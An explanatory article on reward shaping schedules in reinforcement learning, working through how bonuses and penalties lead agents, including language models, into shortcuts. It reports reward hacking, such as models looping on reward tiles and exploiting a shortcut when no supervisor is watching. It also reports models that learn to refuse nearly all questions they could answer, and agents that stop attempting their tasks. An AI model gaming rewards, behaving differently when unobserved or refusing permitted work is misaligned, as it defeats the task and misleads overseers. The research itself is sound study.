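# Reward shaping schedules in reinforcement learning and the shortcuts agents learn from them

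## Rewards, penalties and how they can change during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions maximize a numerical reward. Reward shaping adds bonuses or penalties to the reward that defines the task, usually because the task reward comes too rarely to learn from. A reward shaping schedule is a rule for changing the size of those additions during training. Engineers use shaping to train simulated and physical robots, video game characters and, more recently, large language models. A well-known hazard of shaping is that the program may learn to collect a bonus or avoid a penalty without learning the task.

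### The task and its reward

Suppose a robot has to learn to walk to a door ten metres away. Its control program is the agent. The state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's joint angles, speed and position relative to the door. An action is whatever the agent does next, here a set of motor commands. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. It is now usually a neural network, and learning means changing it. An episode is one attempt, which starts at the starting line and ends when the robot reaches the door or the time limit.

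The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly a reward's value shrinks with delay. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward of 1 adds about 0.82 to the return if it comes at step 200 and about 0.45 if it comes at step 800. A robot rewarded for reaching a goal therefore earns a higher return if it arrives sooner.

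Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else. This task reward, $R$, matches the goal exactly but is almost useless at the start of training. An untrained policy sends more or less random commands to the motors, so the robot falls over and has almost no chance of stumbling ten metres in the right direction. Nearly every episode returns zero, which gives the learning algorithm little basis for preferring one policy to another. Such a reward is called sparse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a preprint that reviews the field, describes two related problems. A reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it, or it may be a single score for a whole attempt, which leaves unclear which of several hundred steps were good.

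So the designer adds something that the robot can earn, or lose, straight away. One obvious candidate is a bonus for each metre gained towards the door, and another is a penalty for falling. Call such an addition a shaping term, $F$. The reward that the agent trains on is then

$$R'_k = R + w_k F$$

where $k$ counts the updates to the policy and $w_k$ is the weight of the shaping term at update $k$. A penalty is a shaping term with negative values. With several terms, each has its own weight, and the training reward is $R$ plus the weighted sum. The schedule is the rule that sets the weights over training, and a reward curriculum is a planned order in which terms enter, change weight or leave.

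Almost all the difficulties of shaping arise because the agent trains on $R'$ but the designer judges it on $R$. Bahrpeyma splits the theory into two questions: when does a solution to the shaped problem also solve the original one, and when is the shaped problem easier to learn? Theorists have solid answers to the first question for certain kinds of shaping term. They know much less about the second, even though the purpose of shaping is to make learning easier.

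### From pigeons to bicycles

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the practice to a day in 1943 when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill. They reinforced successive approximations to the behaviour they wanted until the bird was swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. Skinner first used "shaping" in print in 1951, in a *Scientific American* article on teaching animals. His example was teaching a dog to hold its head high. The trainer sights a horizontal line on the far wall and gives the dog food whenever its head rises above the line. Once that happens often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line and feeds the dog only when its head rises above that one.

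A reporter from *LOOK* magazine doubted this, so he brought Skinner a young Dalmatian and asked him to make it run up a wall. Skinner taped stripes to the wall to gauge the jumps, and in twenty minutes the dog was doing it. Peterson suspects that the choice of breed was partly lucky and that the dog had learned to jump at the stripes, which Skinner had put up only for his own use.

Skinner's procedure had a built-in schedule, because the standard for earning food rose while the food stayed the same. Partly correct behaviour that had earned food earlier stopped earning it. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually adds a second reward to the original one instead, and the agent can keep earning the added reward as long as that reward's weight is above zero.

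In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used shaping, an idea borrowed from behavioural psychology, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable, which probably helped. If the agent earned one point per metre gained and the goal was far away, a circle with a radius of 30 metres would earn it about 60 points a lap for no net progress.

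In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known shaping bugs to terms that were not what they called potential-based. A potential-based term equals the discounted change in some function of the state, and adding it to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

### What the weight does

The walking robot can have the same problem, depending on the shaping weight $w$. Suppose the shaping term gives one point per metre gained towards the door and deducts nothing for retreating. The time limit is 800 steps, and the robot takes 20 steps to walk a metre, so it can cover 40 metres. Without discounting, a robot that walks straight to the door gains ten metres and the task reward, for a return of $10w + 1$. A robot that paces one metre forward and one metre back until time runs out gains twenty metres but never reaches the door, for a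 return of $20w$. Pacing therefore gives the higher return whenever $w$ is above 0.1.

A third policy beats both: the robot paces for 30 metres, then uses its last ten to walk through the door, earning $25w + 1$. Under $R$, with discounting restored, the direct walk scores 0.82, the late arrival 0.45 and endless pacing 0. As the weight approaches zero, the direct walk becomes the best of the three under the training reward as well. This is a large part of the case for lowering a bonus's weight over time, though it doesn't show whether an agent that has already learned to pace will unlearn it.

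Pacing is a shortcut, meaning behaviour that raises the training reward without making the agent better at the task. Reward hacking is the common name in the literature for exploiting a flaw in the training reward, and a shortcut is the behaviour that results. The flaw can be in $R$ itself rather than in the shaping term. For example, if a sensor registers the robot's arrival, the robot might learn to trip the sensor with an outstretched arm. Comparing $R'$ with $R$ will not reveal this flaw, so somebody has to watch the robot to find it.

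Penalties can lead to a shortcut called the inaction trap, a policy that avoids penalties by not attempting the task. Suppose a robot is rewarded for walking to a door and loses a point each time it falls. Before training, it falls nearly every time it tries to walk, so trying returns about −1 and standing still returns 0. Until the robot has reached the door at least once, standing still is the best policy it has tried.

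A shaping reward should sometimes keep a nonzero weight at the end of training. Microsoft's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* illustrates the effect of the weight with an agent that has to move around two walls to reach a goal. With the task reward alone, the agent passes too close to the wall. With too much shaping reward it swings too far out, and with a balance of the two it takes a more central path. The designer in this example cares about the style of movement and wants the shaping reward to influence the finished agent, so lowering its weight to zero would remove the incentive for that style.

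### The basic schedules

The table gives the weight of one shaping term at six points in a training run of 10,000 updates. All the schedules have a maximum weight of 1. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Schedule | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
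| Linear | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Suspension, then warm-up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alternation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Driven by success rate | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The constant weight is the baseline, which is shaping with no schedule. In the step schedule, the weight drops to zero at update 5,000, so the agent's reward changes abruptly. The next three rows are forms of annealing, which means lowering a weight gradually, usually to zero. The linear weight is $1 - k/K$, where $K$ is the length of the run. The cosine weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos(\pi k/K))$, which changes slowly at both ends of the run and fastest in the middle. The exponential weight halves every 2,000 updates, so it falls quickly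 at first and never reaches zero unless the designer cuts it off.

Suspension means keeping a weight at zero for a stretch of training, usually the start, and it suits penalties better than bonuses. In the table, the weight stays at zero for 4,000 updates and then rises linearly to 1 over the next 4,000. This rise is called a warm-up, a term that can also refer to training on an easier reward before the final one. With this schedule, the walking robot would learn to move first and be penalized for falls only later. Alternation switches the shaping term on and off, here every 2,000 updates.

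In all of these schedules, the designer fixes the numbers before training begins. In the last row, the weight is instead calculated during training as 1 minus the share of recent episodes in which the robot reached the door. The imagined success rates are 0, 5, 30, 30, 70 and 95 per cent. The robot makes no progress between updates 4,000 and 6,000, so the weight stays the same, whereas the linear schedule would have removed a fifth of the bonus over that period.

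Bahrpeyma separates measurement-driven schedules by what triggers the change. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states shrinks as the agent's visits add up. In other methods, an outer loop measures performance on the task and adjusts the weights to improve it. Completing a stage in a curriculum or receiving feedback from a human trainer can also trigger a change. The distinction between fixed and measured schedules can blur within a single method. In scheduled auxiliary control, a technique from robotic manipulation, the training program picks among auxiliary goals either at random or through a scheduler that learns from returns on the main task.

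Fixed schedules are the simplest kind, but they appear rarely in the theoretical literature. Of the 21 additive methods in Bahrpeyma's tally, only one follows a schedule fixed in advance. The tally covers works chosen for their theoretical or comparative interest, not found through a systematic search, so it doesn't show how common fixed schedules are in practice.

### Change over training and change within an episode

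A reward can vary without following a schedule. Suppose the designer penalises speed more heavily within two metres of the door, so that the robot does not crash into it. The penalty rises in every episode as the robot gets closer, but the rule is the same at the first update and at the last. Bahrpeyma treats this as a fixed shaping rule applied to a changing state. The same applies to a bonus that depends on which step of a plan the agent has reached, provided the state description includes the step.

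To check whether a reward changes over training or only within an episode, one can record the state, action and next state for one step of the robot's walk, then compute that step's reward at update 1,000 and again at update 9,000. If the two values differ, the reward has changed over training. If they agree for every step one might record, the reward is fixed, even if it fluctuates within an episode. Theorems about fixed rewards then apply unchanged, provided the state includes everything the reward rule depends on, such as the plan step. If $t$ counts steps within an episode and $k$ counts updates to the policy, a penalty that starts at $t = 300$ in every episode is a fixed rule on a state that includes the time, whereas a penalty that starts at $k = 300$ is a schedule.

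### Group-relative training of language models

These terms also apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. Each answer is one episode. The reward generally comes at the end, either from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests, or from a second model trained to predict human preferences. A preference model normally replaces the task reward, and Bahrpeyma counts it as shaping only when it is added to a task reward as an extra term. A length penalty, which lowers the score of long answers, is shaping in the strict sense when it is added to a correctness check.

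Many training algorithms do not use the raw reward. They use an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt turned out than some baseline. In group-relative training the baseline comes from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The best-known algorithm of this type is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The training program samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each of them, and computes for answer $i$

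$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. The update then makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Some variants leave out the division.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem, one right and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

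A length penalty changes this, and lowering its weight does not always weaken its effect. Suppose the four answers run to 1, 2, 3 and 6 thousand tokens, and the penalty is $w$ per thousand. If only the longest answer is right, it scores $1 - 6w$ against $-w$ for the shortest wrong one, and it ranks first as long as $w$ is below 0.2. If all four are wrong, the scores are $-w$, $-2w$, $-3w$ and $-6w$. Both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are proportional to $w$, so $w$ cancels. The advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60 whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.001 (in practice, a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero prevents exact cancellation, which matters at extremely small weights). On problems that the model cannot yet solve, lowering a length penalty from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore leaves its push towards short answers at full strength, and only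 a weight of exactly zero removes it.

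## Why agents exploit early incentives

Early in training, an agent rarely earns the task reward, so that reward has little influence on what it learns. Suppose a language model solves 1 per cent of its practice problems and the training program samples eight answers to each. In 92 per cent of these groups of eight, every answer fails. Any difference between their scores comes from the shaping term, and the update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely whether or not it helps to solve the problem. The updated model produces more of that behaviour and less of everything else, so it has fewer chances to find a correct answer that would reinforce a different behaviour.

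Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, a paper on penalising the bad actions of language model agents, express the first part of this as a formula. In the notation used here, the variance of the scores within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R + wF) = \mathrm{Var}(R) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F) + 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, F)$$

When every attempt at a problem fails, $R$ is the same for all of them, so only the shaping term differs between them. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, as on problems the model has already mastered.

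One experiment by Li and Shi shows how much a shaping term can change a policy that never earns its task reward. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, a task far beyond its ability. When only passing a hidden test earned a reward, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. They then added credits for running tests and making edits, and penalties for repeating a failed command or leaving an edit untested. Productive actions rose to 6.5 per attempt in one run and 11.4 in the other, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi acknowledge that some of this rise was built in because the credits directly rewarded those actions, but the penalised behaviours also declined.

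### A small bonus can push as hard as a large one

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for an answer in the requested format. Eight attempts at a hard problem all fail, but two have the right format and score 0.1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the two formatted answers each get an advantage of 0.075/0.0433 = +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. In the earlier example of group-relative training, the one correct answer among four also got +1.73, so the update reinforces a correctly formatted wrong answer as strongly as it reinforced a right one.

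The size of the bonus cancels, as the weight of the length penalty did earlier. If a share $p$ of the attempts earns a bonus $b$ and the rest earn nothing, the mean is $pb$ and the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{b - pb}{b\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{none}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Neither depends on $b$, so a designer who picks a small bonus to be safe has not made the push any smaller.

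If one of the six unformatted answers is right and scores 1, however, its advantage is +2.62. The two formatted failures drop to −0.15, and the other five unformatted answers are at −0.46. The bonus now only separates the failures from one another. It therefore dominates as long as successes are rare, and the danger is how the policy changes during that time.

The bonus's effect on the advantages changes as more answers earn it. When seven of the eight answers have the format, each of the seven gets an advantage of only +0.38, while the one without it gets −2.65. When all eight have it, the advantages are zero, and if the model still cannot solve the problem, it learns nothing more from either reward. This may not matter for a format bonus, since formatting an answer doesn't make it less correct, but it does matter when the behaviour that earns the bonus replaces the task.

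Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.075 and −0.025, and a smaller bonus would mean a smaller push. (Optimisers such as Adam, which scale each step by the recent size of the gradients, can undo some of this.)

Tiny bonuses also cause problems outside group-relative training. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used MysteryPath, a game in which an invisible path leads across a grid to a goal. An agent that steps off the path goes back to the start and has to remember which steps were safe. The path stays the same within an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, but changes between episodes. The reward for reaching the goal is 1. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that gets its baseline from a second network instead of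 a group of attempts. Each of the six network architectures, five of which had a memory, was trained in ten runs of 20 million steps.

With the task reward alone, the five architectures with memory reached the goal in 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a bonus of about 0.0008 for stepping onto a tile the agent had already visited, success fell to between 2 and 7 per cent. The bonus adds up to at most 0.1 over an episode, a tenth of the value of the goal, so an agent that could find the goal reliably would have no reason to prefer it. But an agent can collect the bonus within a few steps of starting to learn, long before it can find the goal reliably.

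Language models learn similar shortcuts. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments, into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. In the environment called Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The models learned to step onto one arrow, step back and repeat. At the two largest sizes, the visible reward settled at about +22, while a hidden score that measures real progress ended near 0, compared with about 50 for an agent that completes laps. The flaw is in the reward itself, and there is no separate shaping term to remove. But training reinforced the loop for the same reason it reinforced pursuit of the format bonus: the models found it immediately and never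 sampled a full lap, so the update had no better behavior to compare it with.

The same models scored close to the minimum on both measures before this training, so the training caused the gap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid goes straight to the nearest reward and misses alternatives that a less capable agent might have found by accident.

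Several standard remedies failed. Crediting individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference in the two environments where it was tested. Prompting the model to consider unexplored regions helped for a while in Absent Supervisor, an environment with a shortcut that loses points only when a supervisor is present, but the model then found the shortcut and settled on it. A small bonus for randomness in the choice of tokens changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. Choosing tokens more randomly does not produce a different route, because that takes many consistent steps in a direction that is not yet rewarded.

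### The break-even rate

A penalty can do similar harm by discouraging attempts, because avoiding a penalty is as good as earning a bonus. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, each attempt incurs a penalty of 0.05 whether or not it succeeds, and doing nothing scores 0. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ scores $p - 0.05$ on average when it tries. At a success rate of 1 per cent, that average is −0.04, so the agent does better by doing nothing. Trying is better only above 5 per cent, the break-even rate, at which trying and doing nothing have the same expected score.

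When the cost applies to every attempt, the break-even success rate is the cost divided by the reward for success. If the penalty $c$ applies only to failures and success pays 1, the break-even rate is $c/(1+c)$, which is almost the same for small penalties. Delaying the reward raises the break-even rate. With the discount factor of 0.999 used earlier, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 800 is worth 0.45 at the start, so an agent that pays an upfront cost of 0.05 needs a success rate of 11 per cent to break even.

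At a 1 per cent success rate, an agent that loses 0.05 points per attempt loses 5 points, on average, for each success worth 1. Practice might well raise the rate to 50 per cent, and a designer who looks only at the finished agent will think the penalty trivial. In the meantime, however, every update makes the agent less likely to try. It falls into the inaction trap if its likelihood of trying declines faster than its skill improves.

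Group-relative training makes the trap worse. Suppose that the agent tries and fails in six of eight attempts, for a reward of −0.05 each, and does nothing in the other two, for a reward of 0. The two idle attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, just as in the format example, and the size of the penalty again cancels out. If all six had succeeded, the advantages would have the same sizes but opposite signs. Training therefore pushes against trying after six failures as strongly as it pushes for trying after six successes, even though the reward is −0.05 for a failure and 0.95 for a success.

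This raises the break-even success rate, and raises it more the less often the policy tries. When six of the eight try, averaging over the possible numbers of successes shows that the update favours trying only if the success rate exceeds about 23 per cent, not 5. When two try, the threshold is about 36 per cent. When only one tries, its advantage is +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, so it has to succeed more than half the time.

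### Agents that stopped trying

Malegaonkar and colleagues also ran MysteryPath with a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. All six architectures ended with a success rate of 0.00. The agents stopped falling and let every episode run to its limit of 128 steps. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they never had the reward of 1 to learn from.

According to the paper, the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall. That is strictly true only if the agent knows the path, and these agents faced a new invisible path in every episode. Still, a competent agent was clearly better off trying to reach the goal. When Malegaonkar and colleagues kept the penalty but added a bonus for novelty, one of the stronger architectures fell seven times per episode and reached the goal in 63 per cent of episodes. The penalty for seven falls was 0.055, so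 it needed to succeed in only about 5.5 per cent of episodes to break even. A weaker architecture fell 14 times per episode, so it needed to succeed in 11 per cent, and it succeeded in 22 per cent.

The frozen agents' exploration narrowed only in the range of places they visited. They wandered about on tiles they had learned were safe, but still chose their actions quite randomly. Somebody monitoring entropy, the usual measure of that randomness, would have seen nothing wrong.

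It is less clear why the novelty bonuses freed the agents. One of the two bonuses averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other only 0.3 times, yet both restored the stronger architecture to nearly the same success rate. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus works by getting the agent moving, not by outweighing the penalty. That may be right, but the agent receives the smaller bonus only on first visits, so the bonus could easily exceed the penalty at exactly the steps where the agent has to risk a fall, despite its low average.

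The extreme case is to remove the task reward altogether. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. When the only signal was a penalty for each proof step that produced an error, success fell to about zero on all three seeds. Training did not collapse on any seed with three other signals, each of which only gave credit for some kind of valid step. With a mixture of penalty and credit, two seeds collapsed and the third reached a perfect score.

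The penalty-only result confirms that a model can find the inaction trap, but it doesn't test a shaping term against a task reward. Because success earns nothing, no success rate can offset the penalty, and giving up is the best policy. Li and Shi warn that the magnitudes are noisy at this scale and ask readers to rely only on the pattern of which signals survived. They also state in their acknowledgements that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

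An agent can also get stuck because idleness earns a bonus. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents in the CARLA simulator with a reward from an older system, Roach, that adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. The agents' average driving score over five seeds was 34 when each step of the learning algorithm used a batch of 256 samples, but 2 when the batch was 1,024.

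On many routes, the agents trained on large batches had learned not to drive. A car parked in the right lane and facing the right way earns the position and orientation rewards and loses only the speed reward. By the end of training, the agents had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches make it easier for learning to get stuck because they reduce the noise in the updates. The break-even arithmetic can identify a trap in a reward but cannot predict whether a given learning algorithm will get stuck in it, so it cannot explain why the results differed when the reward was the same.

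Another loophole in the Roach reward was its speed term, which gives full reward for standing still at a red light. CARLA's lights are red most of the time, and some agents learned to sit through the short green phase and wait for the next red. Many of them eventually stopped doing this, but even after training, their policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably because the light might turn red and they could collect the reward for stopping.

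If every step carries a penalty, an agent may lose the fewest points by ending the episode early. Çağatan and Zhao found this in Island Navigation, where the agent loses a point per step and has to reach a goal without walking into the water. Both the goal and the water end the episode. An agent that drowns on its fifth step has lost 5 points in step penalties, while one that wanders for 50 steps without finding the goal has lost 50. The smaller models learned to head for the water. They apparently misidentified it as the goal, and GRPO reinforced the mistake because the short episodes scored better than the others in their group. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal, but other runs at that size did not do so reliably.

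### Learning not to answer

Language models often invent an answer when they don't know one. A popular remedy is to score a correct answer +1, a wrong answer $-\lambda$ and a refusal 0. On average, answering then scores better than refusing only if the chance of being correct is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50 per cent for $\lambda = 1$ and 82 per cent for $\lambda = 4.5$. A model that knew its chances on each question would answer only those above that threshold. But Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can produce a model that declines almost everything, including questions it knows the answer to.

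They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. They then tested it on 500 separate questions that it could answer well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

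The reward signal from the hard questions made the model less likely to answer the easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed only that signal in a control run, the median probability of answering the 500 easy questions stayed at 1.000. The model uses largely the same parameters to decide whether to answer each question, so the quickest way to stop losing points on hard questions is to become less likely to answer anything. In their mathematical analysis, a policy with a separate adjustable number for each question does not collapse and ends up close to the rational rule. Whether a neural network keeps answering may therefore depend on whether answering gains points on average across all questions, because questions that lose points can also make it less likely to answer those that gain them.

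Once the model has stopped answering, it has trouble starting again. Its probability of answering is $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number that the model computes and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This probability changes with $v$ at a rate of $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.008 when it answers 0.8 per cent of the time. The gradient of the reward with respect to $v$ is multiplied by this factor. Training of this kind usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which engineers rely on to prevent such drift. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's gradient on the decision to answer is multiplied by the same factor, so the penalty's effect weakens as the model stops answering, when it is needed. At the end of the collapsed runs, the measured gradient of the task reward was 0, compared with 108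 in the control at the same update.

A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model shows that a model that stops answering questions can later start again. At first, the model answered only about half of the questions it could answer correctly. Within ten updates it stopped answering, and it did not answer for roughly 6,000 more. Between updates 6,300 and 7,900, its median probability of answering rose to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still declined many questions it could have answered.

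A model that answers everything has a negative average score here, and one that refuses everything scores 0. The reward curve therefore rises as the model refuses more often, so the usual training chart would not have revealed the problem.

These runs used a learning rule that does not divide by the standard deviation, so division did not cause the collapse. Che and colleagues analyse the effect of division separately. When answers become so rare that a group of $G$ attempts contains only one, that answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong. The advantage no longer depends on the size of $\lambda$, so the break-even rate is 50 per cent whatever the designer intended. For the 0.05 charge in the earlier example, division raised the break-even rate from 5 per cent to 50. With $\lambda = 4.5$, it lowers the rate from 82 per cent to 50, so training encourages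 the model to answer questions that the designer wanted it to leave unanswered.

### Where similar penalties did no harm

Malegaonkar and colleagues applied a comparable penalty in another game, MemoryS13, and performance did not collapse. The agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. An episode can last up to 845 steps, and each action reduces the reward by 1/845. The success rates of the five architectures with a memory ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 with the penalty and from 0.49 to 0.86 without it, and the variation between runs was large enough to account for the difference.

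The paper's explanation is that MemoryS13 has no state in which the agent can wait without penalty, but its own appendix lists a "done" action that carries no penalty and can be repeated indefinitely. The break-even rate offers a better explanation. An agent that ignores the first object and guesses at the junction is right half the time. A walk of 50 moves carries a total penalty of 0.06, so the agent needs to be right only 6 per cent of the time to break even. In MysteryPath, an agent had to remember a whole path before it could count on any reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues did not test this explanation, which one could do by raising the penalty for moves in MemoryS13 until guessing no longer has a positive expected return.

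In the work on abstention, a simulation by Che and colleagues comes close to that test. The model had a 90 per cent chance of answering some questions correctly and a 20 per cent chance on others, with an average of 55 per cent. With $\lambda = 1$, the break-even rate was 50 per cent, below the model's average, and the model kept answering. With $\lambda = 4.5$, the break-even rate was 82 per cent, and the model ended up answering nothing, even when it had a good internal signal of which questions were easy and the best policy would have answered 47 per cent of all questions. Two other research groups have trained real language models with $\lambda = 1$ and reduced invented answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues conjecture that those training sets contained enough answerable questions to keep the average above the break-even rate.

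The choice of what to penalise matters as well. Li and Shi trained a four-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting a database. Destructive actions fell from 3.7 per episode to 0.7, and productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The model kept trying even though it solved only about one task in ten, with or without the penalty. An agent can do the job without deleting a database, so the penalty did not punish it for trying. Their method also rewards good actions, which may explain some of the extra activity.

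The same researchers got the opposite result on a benchmark of airline customer service, where they rewarded the model for following generic rules, such as confirming before making a call that changes a record. The easiest way to obey such a rule is never to make the call, and within a handful of iterations the policy stopped making these calls, even though the task required them. This didn't happen when the researchers replaced the generic rules with steps that the task itself requires, such as looking up a reservation before changing it. However, they also faded out these rewards early, and the model did no better than one trained on the task reward alone.

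Jaeger and colleagues designed their own driving reward, which pays up to 100 points in proportion to the share of the route completed. A collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point, a penalty they kept small so that the agent would not lose points for starting to drive. An agent that crashes after 2 per cent of the route therefore still scores more than one that never moves, provided it has not broken other rules. On a one-kilometre route, the break-even point is ten metres. With batches of 1,024, where the Roach reward had produced agents that barely drove, this reward gave a driving score of 38. With batches of 256 it gave only 21, against 34 for Roach, so Roach's bonuses helped the agent learn at the smaller batch size even though they trapped it at the larger one.

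## What a changing reward does to the best policy and to the learner

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping terms leave the best policies unchanged, whatever fixed weight the designer gives them. These terms have the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before an action, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. For the walking robot, the potential could be the number of metres gained towards the door. A metre forward then earns about one point and a metre back costs about one, so pacing no longer pays, and neither would riding a bicycle in circles.

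### How the potentials cancel

Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of $s_1$ enters the sum as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ at the first step and as $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ at the next, so the two terms cancel. The same happens for every state between the first and the last, which is called telescoping. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No action can affect this term, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

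The same holds for single decisions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Shaping changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma points out, but looping cannot raise the total.

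Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer can assume more about the task. A different bonus may still be safe for a particular robot, but its form alone doesn't guarantee that.

The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learner, a condition that *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states explicitly. The condition is easy to break because the natural way to write a progress bonus is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with no $\gamma$. If the learner discounts by 0.999, the potentials then fail to cancel by $0.001\,\Phi(s_t)$ at each intermediate step, before discounting, which gives the agent a small reward for being in states with a high potential.

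### Where the episode ends

Most training uses episodes that end, and in these $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which this term reverses the agent's preference. From a state with potential 0, the agent can end the episode at either of two goals. One goal gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, their returns are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the goal with zero reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

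His remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends, even if it ends because the agent runs out of time. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Leaving out the last shaping reward, which Grześ had suggested in earlier work, is not enough, because the states just before the two goals can differ in potential in the same way.

As a result, when the robot reaches the door, it loses the almost ten points it collected on the way and gains the task reward of 1. A robot that times out at nine metres also loses its nine points, so neither ends up with any net shaping reward. If the designer instead defines the potential as minus the distance to the door, the potential at the door is already zero, so the robot loses no points by arriving.

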